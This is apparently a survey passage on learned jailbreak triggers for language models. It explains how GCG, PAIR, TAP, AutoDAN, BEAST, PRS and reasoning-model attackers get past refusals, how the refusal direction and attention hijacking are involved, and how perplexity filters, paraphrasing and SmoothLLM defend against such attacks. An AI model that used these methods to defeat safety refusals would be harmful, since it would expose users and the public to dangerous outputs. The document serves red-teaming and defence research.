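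To see how the models did it, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured the change in the network's final layer. Tokens from the original text usually mattered more than the added ones. The intermediate layers also seemed to restore some of the word order. One scrambled text contained "last sold Brandon He", and when the team converted the activations to tokens, "Brandon", "He" and "sold" appeared in that order. This is weak evidence, because a model that has just processed "He" would probably predict a verb anyway.

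The search in this study started from the words of the original text. The results were much worse when the team removed those words from the starting point and barred the search from using them. The experiment therefore shows that models can extract keywords from noise and infer how they fit together. A jailbreak suffix has no natural-language original to preserve, so its tokens may work differently.

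### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, asked which tokens of a learned prompt matter. They used GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia 6.9B, a base model, produce a chosen harmless continuation. They then deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all tokens. Punctuation, digits and code fragments made up nearly half of the deleted tokens but only a quarter of those that remained.

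The last token of a prompt was almost never removable. It usually led naturally into the continuation, and the pair of tokens at the boundary between the two was about as common in the training data as pairs in ordinary text. Most pairs inside the prompts never appeared in the training data.

Next, the team replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens had hundreds of substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, often with unrelated meanings. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens fillers. Other tokens, the keywords, had only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Keywords are the most readable part of a learned prompt. The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. The marked tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so people can partly identify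 the influential tokens. But the researchers could see the continuation while marking tokens, so the result does not show that anyone could predict a prompt's effect in advance.

Ordinary prompts had similar properties. The team could delete an average of 61% of the tokens from natural text without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. If many tokens in ordinary text have no effect on the continuation, useless tokens in a trigger need no special explanation.

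Other experiments found learned prompts to be more fragile. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the output changed more for garbled prompts than for natural ones. In *Talking Nonsense*, removing or replacing one token made over 70% of the successful prompts fail, or more than 80% according to the paper's summary. Removing all punctuation broke 97% of them. These results are compatible with a fifth of the tokens being useless, because a token deleted at random is usually one that matters. A token can also have several harmless substitutes even if deleting it breaks the prompt.

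Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, applied the question to jailbreak suffixes. Their method gives each of the $n$ tokens a mask value $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by it. The optimizer minimizes

$$L + \lambda \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on the target reply. The second term pushes all the mask values down, but a token that the attack needs keeps a high value because weakening it would raise $L$. The program deletes tokens whose values fall below a threshold, and restores them if the loss goes up.

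With ordinary GCG, this shortened 20-token suffixes by an average of only 4.1%, or less than one token, and 30-token suffixes by 7.5%. The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate across three models stayed at 77% for the 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the 30-token ones, though the team tested only 50 requests and judged success by checking for refusal phrases. Most of a GCG suffix seems to contribute to the attack, although Mu and colleagues emphasize the redundancy they found. They classify more than 83% of the tokens as having a high impact in most cases.

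*Mask-GCG* also reports that punctuation and function words got the lowest mask values. This seems to contradict the 97% figure from *Talking Nonsense*, but the tests were very different. Cherepanova and Zou removed all the punctuation from finished prompts that had to produce an exact sentence. Mask-GCG removes tokens during the search, so the search can adjust the remaining ones, and it counts any reply without a refusal as a success. Neither result settles how much punctuation matters in a finished jailbreak suffix.

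### Triggers as points near their target text

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) proposes an early geometric explanation of what triggers do to the network. A language model turns a text into vectors, and texts on similar subjects tend to have similar vectors. A trigger might work because its vector is close to those of the texts it is meant to produce, so the model continues the trigger as it would continue those texts.

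The team tested this on the smallest GPT-2, using the 2019 trigger for racist text. They averaged the last-layer vectors over each sentence, then mapped the averages to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together. The trigger and its variants were near the racist target sentences and farther from ordinary sentences on subjects such as climate change.

This evidence is correlational. The trigger contained the name of a racial group, so it would probably have been close to texts about race even if it had no effect. UMAP can also distort distances, as the team acknowledges. Two other triggers, one for texts against vaccination and one for texts in favor of a flat Earth, also lay near sentences that took the opposite position. Both triggers produced text on both sides, which fits the idea that closeness reflects the subject more than the opinion. GPT-2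 also had no refusals to overcome, and being close to a subject does not explain why an aligned model stops refusing.

### The refusal direction

A later account concerns refusal itself. At each layer, a network has a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction in the space of these vectors. As *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* describes their method, they averaged the activations for harmful and harmless instructions separately and subtracted one average from the other:

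$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

To test whether this direction matters, they removed it from every activation $h$ while the model was running. With $\hat{r}$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For example, if $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). With this component removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but they do not show that triggers work by suppressing that direction.

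*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tests a version of that idea with Activation-Guided GCG. The search is the same as in GCG, but the loss is the size of the activations' component along $\hat{r}$, and there is no target reply. One version covers a single layer and token position. The broadest averages over all $N$ layers and all $M$ positions:

$$\frac{1}{NM} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big( h_i^{(l)} \cdot \hat{r} \big)^2$$

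The table shows success rates on Llama 2 7B for suffixes learned in 200 steps, according to three judges.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

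The broadest loss did best when replies were judged by phrase matching. The paper takes this as a sign that refusal is spread over many layers and positions, but adds that a broader loss may just give the optimizer more gradient information. The advantage mostly disappeared under the other judges. The broadest loss did slightly worse than the single-position one under the HarmBench classifier, and neither produced many harmful answers. The suffixes mostly changed how Llama 2 worded its replies, whereas removing the direction produced harmful answers more than half the time.

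This experiment changes an internal quantity by changing the input, and a suffix that changes this quantity may also change many others. Huang and colleagues provide better support, since their penalty on the refusal direction greatly raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 under a stricter judge. Suppressing the direction evidently helps a trigger, but these results do not establish that ordinary GCG triggers succeed by doing so.

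The paper's finding that larger models are more resistant comes from a different method, Soft-GCG, which uses a continuous relaxation and a target reply. Its success rate on Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 100% with 270 million parameters to 58% with 1 billion, 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. The 100% is not a real success rate, because the experiment relied on phrase matching to judge success and the smallest model had become incoherent. The paper suggests that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but this experiment did not measure refusal representations. Compute was limited, so the drop could also mean that the search was too short for the larger models.

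### Attention at the end of the prompt

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) give the most detailed account of how triggers act inside a model. They studied how GCG suffixes affect the special tokens between the user's message and the reply, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They optimized 1,200 suffixes, each on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

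Only attention carries information between token positions in the network, so the team could block a route by setting its attention to zero in every layer. Blocking the route from the suffix to the final special tokens made nearly all of the previously successful attacks fail. Blocking the direct route from the suffix to the reply only occasionally made them fail.

To test whether the suffix mattered only because it produced an affirmative opening, the team wrote that opening into the reply themselves. Blocking the route to the special tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce the opening.

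They also tried to make failed attacks succeed. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, they copied the attention layers' output at the special tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked. Because both experiments intervene inside the model, together they are strong evidence that these few positions largely decide the outcome. However, the copied output includes information from the request and the rest of the prompt as well as from the suffix.

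To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last special token. If $y$ is the total output in a layer and $y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance is

$$\frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25. Dominance values for all tokens always add up to 1.

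GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution nearly disappeared. The team calls this hijacking, and it may explain how a model can answer a request without first refusing it. Little information about the request reaches the position where the model chooses the first word of its reply, but the model can still use the request directly when it generates later tokens.

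Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance. In the layer with the strongest relationship, the rank correlation over 350 suffixes was a moderate 0.55. The correlation persisted when measured only on prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested for causation by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the special tokens to the suffix. The share of requests on which an average suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Weakening the strongest attention links while the models were running cut GCG's success on all three. So attention to the suffix contributes to universality, though the small gain on Qwen suggests that other factors matter too.

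### Accidents of one network or shared features

Triggers might work because of accidents in a particular network or because of features that many models learn. In the first case, a trigger should rarely work on other models, and explaining it would reveal little about them. In the second, developers could study one model and expect to find similar weaknesses in others.

"Nobody" clearly belongs to the second case, since the bias is in the data and any model trained on it can learn it. Several results suggest that some language-model triggers belong there too. Some jailbreak triggers transfer to other models. Duan and colleagues' scrambled texts were also useful with five models that weren't used in the search. Melamed and colleagues tested garbled prompts from Vicuna on a range of other models. For nearly all of these models, GPT-4 gave top marks to more than half of the answers, including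 75% of Gemini Pro's. But many of these strings kept keywords from a readable prompt, so the other models may have responded to the keywords and ignored the rest.

The fragility of these triggers suggests that they also depend partly on quirks of a particular model. A prompt that stops working when it loses one token probably relies on an exact combination of tokens that may not affect another network in the same way. The effect of model size on transfer is also inconsistent. In the Pythia family, where the models differ only in size, garbled prompts from large models worked well on small ones, but prompts from small models worked less well on large ones. *RLPrompt* reports the opposite pattern for its own prompts, on other models and easier tasks.

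Both explanations can be true of the same trigger. A suffix could contain a few keywords that many models respond to, together with tokens that the search fitted to one network. That would be consistent with the poor transfer of triggers that must produce exact strings. All three models showed the attention effect, but Ben-Tov and colleagues learned separate suffixes for each, so it remains unclear whether a trigger that transfers captures attention in both models or works differently in the second.

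## How token-level search differs from natural-language prompt search

GCG and related attacks search over tokens, and most of the triggers they find are unreadable. Another family of attacks searches over ordinary prose. One language model writes a prompt, receives the victim model's response, and tries again, which automates the work of people who write jailbreaks by hand. Several methods don't fit the division papers often make between unreadable attacks that use gradients and readable attacks that don't.

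### Prompts that a language model writes and revises

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It runs an attacker model, the victim model and a judge in a loop:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to get an answer to a given harmful request.
2. The victim answers the prompt.
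3. The judge decides whether the answer carries out the request.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the answer and the score, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

The attacker model is given the whole history of the attempt, but the victim receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. PAIR normally runs 30 of these loops in parallel and stops each after three prompts, so it sends the victim at most 90 prompts per request.

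In updated experiments from the July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, PAIR used Mixtral as the attacker model and succeeded on 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna 13B, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. Successful attacks took an average of 10, 33 and 24 queries respectively. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.

Repeated refinement contributed little to PAIR's success. PAIR was most likely to succeed with its first or second prompt, and in very long runs the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76% when Chao and colleagues removed the example attacks from the attacker model's instructions, but only to 87% when they left out the notes on what to improve. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to depend on what the attacker model learned in training and on its human-written instructions.

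*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop into a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards those whose request has changed. The victim model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. TAP stops when a prompt works or after ten rounds.

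The check for off-topic prompts and the repetition of the request in GCG's target reply are both meant to keep the model's answer on the original request, since an answer to a different question is useless to the attacker.

On 50 AdvBench requests, TAP succeeded on 90% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR succeeded on 60% with 39.6 queries. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP reached 84%, but only 48% when the attacker model wrote one variation at a time. Without the off-topic check, TAP reached 72% and needed more than twice as many queries, because off-topic prompts could take all ten places in the next round. Like PAIR, TAP did badly on Llama 2, succeeding on 4% of requests.

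### Differences in signal, cost and results

GCG changes one token at a time and measures the loss exactly, so it can detect progress long before the victim model's answer changes. If a change to the prompt doubles the probability of the target opening from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss falls by 0.69 and GCG keeps the change. PAIR would almost certainly get a refusal both before and after. But a refusal may include the reason for it, and PAIR's attacker model, unlike GCG, can use that reason to rewrite the whole prompt at once.

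PAIR and TAP need only the victim's answers, so they work directly on closed models, without a surrogate.

The resource use of the two methods is harder to compare. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR took 34 seconds and about three cents per success on Vicuna, whereas GCG took 1.8 hours on an A100 GPU and used about 256,000 queries. But a GCG query is usually one forward pass that scores a short target reply on the attacker's own copy of the model. A PAIR query produces a full answer and also requires calls to the attacker model and the judge, all running on hardware that the attacker rents through an API. PAIR must also search again for every request, while a universal GCG trigger can be reused without further search. PAIR clearly needs fewer resources to attack a closed model with a few requests, but the query ratio exaggerates its advantage.

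Prompts from natural-language search also seem to transfer better to some models. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG. But GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, with 57% compared with PAIR's 52%. Chao and colleagues suggest that meaningful prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they learned from similar data. Mehrotra and colleagues, who found a similar gap, add that developers may have updated their models to resist GCG.

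Readable attacks can lack variety. PAIR's instructions offer three approaches: role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. PAIR found 82 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna using role play alone, almost as many as the 88 it found using all three. Liao and Sun showed that GCG can find thousands of different working triggers for one request. These are hard for a person to sort into types.

A successful natural-language prompt is more immediately useful to a developer than an unreadable trigger because it suggests a category of training examples to add. If a victim model refuses a request but answers it as part of a story, the developer can write more examples with fictional settings. The story may not be the reason the prompt worked, so the developer still has to test other stories and wordings.

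### Readable prompts from gradients and other mixed cases

Two teams independently gave the name AutoDAN to attacks that produce readable prompts. One uses gradients and the other doesn't.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, wrote the trigger from left to right, as a language model writes text. For each new token, the program adds the gradient estimate to a measure of how naturally the token continues the text, and uses the total to make a shortlist. It then calculates an exact score for each shortlisted token $v$:

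$$w \log p(y \mid x, t, v) + \log p(v \mid x, t)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $t$ is the trigger so far, $y$ is the target reply, and $w$ is a weight. The first term rewards progress towards the target reply, and the second rewards fluency. The program picks the next token at random, favoring tokens with higher scores.

This formula gives the attack more influence where the language allows more choice. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, their fluency scores differ by only 0.41, so a small advantage for the attack can decide between them. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001, the scores differ by 6.86, and the program will usually choose the natural continuation. In the team's example, almost any word can follow "by", but the token after "by inject" is nearly always "ing".

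On Vicuna 7B, the resulting triggers had an average perplexity of 12, compared with an average of 287,884 for GCG's triggers and a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. Universal triggers from this AutoDAN worked on 88.0% of new requests, compared with 96.4% for GCG's. A perplexity filter did not change AutoDAN's success rate but reduced GCG's to zero. GCG with an added fluency penalty reached only 21.1% behind the filter. Most of these rates come from checking for refusal phrases, which overstated success on Vicuna by about 10 percentage points relative to human labels.

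Some of the triggers used the same tactics as jailbreaks written by people, such as instructions to answer in a fictional setting, in Korean or as Python code. The search didn't start from any known jailbreak, but these tactics may still come partly from Vicuna's training text, because Vicuna's predictions determine which continuations count as natural.

The other AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), is a genetic algorithm. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak, which a language model rewrites into a population of prompts. The algorithm calculates each prompt's loss on the usual affirmative opening, keeps the best prompts, swaps sentences between others, and has the language model reword some of the results. It also scores individual words by the average success of the prompts that contain them, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. The method uses no gradients,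 but calculating the loss requires the victim's token probabilities, not just its written answers.

On Llama 2, this AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 45.4% for GCG and 2.3% for the original handwritten jailbreak. The starting text mattered a lot, since a simpler version of the algorithm succeeded 27.3% of the time when it started from a plain instruction and 41.5% when it started from the handwritten jailbreak. The method is therefore partly a way to repair handwritten jailbreaks that no longer work.

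*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) presents BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. It keeps $k$ versions of the suffix and draws $k$ possible next tokens for each from the victim model's predictions. It measures the loss of all $k^2$ candidates and keeps the best $k$. Because the added tokens are probable under the victim model, the suffix stays fairly readable. A larger $k$ makes the attack stronger but slower, and makes the suffix less readable because it lets in less probable tokens. On Vicuna 7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds with $k=3$, and on 98% in 2.65 minutes with $k=15$. With a limit of one minute, it reached 89% on Vicuna but only 9% on Llama 2. These rates are generous, since an attack counted as a success if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase.

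A trained generator can write readable suffixes too. Paulus and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model, AdvPrompter, to do this. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) mention AdvPrompter alongside gradient-based suffix search and describe the output of automated methods like these as semantically meaningless. That description fits GCG, and would fit the generator AmpleGCG, but it doesn't fit AdvPrompter.

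PRS, which Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, combines a prose template with token-level search. It places the request inside the template, adds a suffix, and tries random replacements for the suffix's tokens, keeping those that lower the loss. Boreiko and colleagues class PRS as discrete optimization, like GCG, but Mehrotra and colleagues list the same work among template-based attacks.

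| Method | What the search changes | What guides the search | Access to the victim | Readable by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Any token of the trigger | Gradient and exact loss | Weights | No |
| PRS | Any token of the suffix | Exact loss | Token probabilities | Template only |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | The next token | Gradient, exact loss and fluency | Weights | Yes |
| BEAST | The next token | Exact loss on plausible tokens | Token probabilities | Mostly |
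| AutoDAN (Liu) | Words and sentences | Exact loss | Token probabilities | Yes |
| AdvPrompter | A whole suffix | Earlier training | Answers, once trained | Yes |
| PAIR and TAP | A whole prompt | Answers and a judge's score | Answers | Yes |

The size of each change, the use of gradients and the readability of the result are separate choices, though the usual division between token-level and natural-language search groups them together. The gradient-based AutoDAN, for example, uses gradients and still produces prose. The division also doesn't capture whether an attack needs token probabilities or only answers, or how much human writing it relies on. PRS and Liu's AutoDAN rely on a great deal of human writing, while GCG relies on none.

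### Five attacks under one perplexity limit

The success rates above come from different requests, judges and victim models, so they can't rank the methods. Boreiko and colleagues compared five of them under the same conditions: GCG, PRS, Liu's AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR. Every prompt had to stay below a limit on perplexity. The team calculated perplexity from counts of neighboring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text, so the score did not depend on any particular language model. The estimated probability that token $b$ follows token $a$ is

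$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a, b)}{C(a)}$$

where $C$ is the number of times the token or pair occurs. The team added one to the count of each pair so that no pair had a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven neighboring pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities:

$$\left( \prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})} \right)^{1/7}$$

The perplexity limit was 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary text satisfied. If an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a very odd one 1 in a billion, a window with five ordinary pairs and two odd ones has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes. With four ordinary and three odd, the perplexity is 100,000 and the window fails. The limit therefore rules out continuous gibberish but doesn't require readable prose. It can also reject readable prose in other languages, as it did for 69% of the test requests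 when the team translated them into Finnish.

The team tested the attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests and graded the replies with the HarmBench classifier. All ten models received Meta's cautious system prompt for Llama 2. The team also counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, but let each attack stop by its own rule, so the attacks did not have equal compute budgets.

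The original versions of GCG and PRS had success rates of almost zero under the limit. The team then adapted every attack to it. GCG considered only swaps that kept the prompt below the limit, and PRS drew mainly on common token pairs. The other three attacks discarded any candidates that broke the limit. Average success rates across the ten models were as follows:

- PRS fell from 89% without the limit to 82% with it.
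- GCG fell from 28% to 24%.
- AutoDAN fell from 22% to 19%.
- PAIR stayed at 13%.
- BEAST stayed at 10%.

So token-level attacks lost little when adapted to the limit, and the two that normally produce gibberish still had the highest averages. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimization clearly outperforms attacks that rely on language models. Their evidence is strong for PRS but much weaker for GCG, which beat all three readable attacks on six of the ten models under the limit. AutoDAN did better than GCG on both Gemma models and Starling, and BEAST did better on the smallest Llama 3.2, where GCG never succeeded.

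PRS's lead also can't be credited to token search alone, because the method includes a prose template. The comparison doesn't include PRS without the template or GCG with it. The result is better evidence for combining prose with searched tokens than for choosing one over the other.

The shared test conditions probably put some attacks at a disadvantage. Liu's AutoDAN succeeded on 1% of requests on Llama 2 7B under these conditions, even without the perplexity limit. Liu and colleagues had reported 60.8% on the same model without standing instructions, and they say their method does badly when Llama 2 has cautious ones. BEAST reached 32% on Vicuna 13B, compared with 82% in its own paper, where the judge was more lenient. The ranking therefore applies to models with protective instructions and might differ without them.

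A stricter limit had a much larger effect. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate when the team lowered the limit so that it rejected 5% of ordinary text. With a limit based on Llama 2's own perplexity scores instead of pair counts, PRS still succeeded on 62% of the requests but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a limit of this kind can seem more protective than it is, because researchers with a fixed budget may give up before they find an attack.

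### Reasoning models as attackers

The attacker models in PAIR and TAP were weak by later standards. Hagendorff and colleagues used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine victim models, trying to obtain answers to 70 harmful requests. PAIR's victims see one prompt at a time, but these victims saw the whole conversation, so an attacker could begin with harmless questions and escalate gradually. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. The team counted only the maximum score, meant for detailed instructions a layperson could follow, as a success.

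The paper's headline success rate, 97.14%, is the share of requests (68 of 70) that succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and victim, not the share of conversations that succeeded.

Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one victim on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 on 13%. Among the victims, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-score answer to at least one of the four attackers on 3% of requests, o4-mini on 34%, GPT-4o on 61% and DeepSeek-V3 on 90%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date for current products.

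The researchers attribute the attacks' success to reasoning ability. When they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model without this kind of reasoning, only 4 of 900 replies received the maximum score. This supports their explanation, but the test covered only one attacker and a subset of the requests. Reasoning is also not sufficient, since Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the victim or lost track of its role as the attacker. Human guidance remained important too. The attackers mostly used persuasion methods suggested in their instructions, and a bare order to jailbreak the victim did not appear to work.

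Still, the setup is much simpler than TAP's, with no branching, no pruning and no judge guiding the search. The attack is also a whole conversation, so no single prompt has to work by itself, a difference that the comparison of token-level and prompt-level search leaves out. Hagendorff and colleagues did not test token-level attacks, so their results can't show which kind is stronger on recent models.

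Researchers can also train a model specifically to write attacks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes "investigator agents" from 2025 that were trained by reinforcement learning to write inputs that produce a chosen behavior. The agents found readable tactics that have little to do with persuasion, such as repetition and giving the target model text to continue. Agents with only a billion parameters succeeded against much larger models.

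### Uses in safety testing

Prompt search is more practical for testing a closed product because the tester needs only the access a customer has. Chao and colleagues also propose using PAIR's prompts as training data for safer models, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest a similar role for TAP in RLHF, where people would otherwise have to write many of the harmful prompts.

Token-level search is more useful to testers who have the weights and want to know a model's worst-case behavior, as in the *Claudini* team's 2026 test of Meta-SecAlign-70B. Learned triggers are also convenient for studying a model's internals, since a researcher can produce hundreds for one model, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did.

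A model can resist one kind of search and fail against the other. For Llama 2 7B, Mehrotra and colleagues list success rates of 4% for TAP, 0% for PAIR and 54% for GCG, with the GCG figure taken from the PAIR paper. The 2024 revision of that paper reports only 2% for GCG on the same model in its main test, which used different requests and a different judge, so even this contrast depends on the setup. Testing one method of each kind may not be enough either. When Boreiko and colleagues attacked the smallest Llama 3.2 without the perplexity limit, GCG succeeded on 1% of requests and PAIR on 2%. Those two results alone would make the model look almost completely safe, but PRS succeeded on 95% of requests.

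## Defences against learned triggers

Most learned triggers are unreadable, and many fail once a few of their characters change. The simplest defences exploit one of these weaknesses without changing the model. Other defences retrain the model to make triggers harder to find.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is under a language model and rejects the prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so every request without a trigger passed. When they added 20-token GCG triggers, at most 1% of the prompts passed on any of five open models.

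A perplexity filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a trigger when the prompt is long. Suppose the filter rejects prompts with a perplexity above 1,000, and the average loss per token is 3 for ordinary text and 10 for a 20-token trigger. With a 10-token request, the average loss over the prompt is 7.67, which gives a perplexity of about 2,100, so the filter rejects the prompt. With a 30-token request, the average loss is 5.8 and the perplexity is only about 330, so the prompt passes. A windowed filter, which checks short stretches separately, would reject both prompts because ten tokens from inside the trigger have a perplexity of about 22,000. Using ten-token windows, Jain and colleagues caught every attack they tested.

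Both filters also rejected harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed one 8.9%. If one prompt in a hundred is an attack and the plain filter catches them all, about six of every seven prompts it rejects are harmless. Jain and colleagues considered this error rate untenable for a filter used alone.

Perplexity filters are especially unreliable on short prompts, where one odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" as 137 and for "This film is goodd" as 1,045. A threshold of 1,000 would reject the second sentence because of a typing error.

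In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) compared about 1,400 GCG prompts with 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the GCG prompts. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, or contained code, mathematics or languages other than English. Since a trigger makes a prompt longer, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. This raised their combined score for detections and false alarms from 87.2% to 94.2%. According to their results table, the classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

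In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions for Gemini. Here too, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. Flagging individual tokens instead of whole prompts, as *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes, may reduce the damage from false alarms. But it would still depend on the attack looking odd, and the gradient-based AutoDAN passes perplexity filters because its triggers read like prose.

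An attacker who knows about the filter can also add perplexity to the loss. When Jain and colleagues did this with GCG, the optimizer had difficulty producing triggers that both worked and had low perplexity. Its 20-token triggers succeeded 32% of the time without a filter, and only 17% got past the windowed filter. For 10-token triggers, the figures were 52% and 32%. GCG remained almost as effective when Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to a perplexity limit, but their main limit was lenient enough to accept almost all ordinary text.

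### Paraphrasing and retokenization

If a trigger depends on an exact combination of tokens, rewriting the prompt may destroy it while preserving the request. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | With trigger | With trigger, paraphrased | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
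| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the trigger's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with nearly everything even without the trigger, so there were few refusals to restore. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, also refused to paraphrase some harmful requests, which gave the system another way to stop them.

Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. ChatGPT, used as the paraphraser, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it, and the target model then received the answer as its prompt. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights could also attack it directly. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, GCG found an input that Llama 2 "paraphrased" into a chosen ten-token adversarial string. This would be harder if the attacker did not know which model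 did the paraphrasing.

Retokenization changes how the tokenizer divides the text but leaves the text itself the same. A tokenizer normally builds long tokens by merging short pieces. If it skips some merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". Skipping 40% of merges reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on Falcon. It also increased the share of harmful requests without a trigger that Vicuna answered, from 6% to 11%. The models had apparently learned to refuse normally tokenized requests and refused less reliably when the tokenization changed.

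### SmoothLLM: a vote over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. A defender does not know which part of a prompt is the suffix, so their method alters characters throughout the prompt:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
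2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Use a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer from the side that won.

Suppose each altered copy has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer. With ten copies, a harmful answer wins the vote only if at least six copies produce one, which has a probability of 0.6%. If the chance per copy is 60%, voting raises the overall chance of a harmful answer to 63%. Voting therefore helps only when the attack fails on most of the altered copies.

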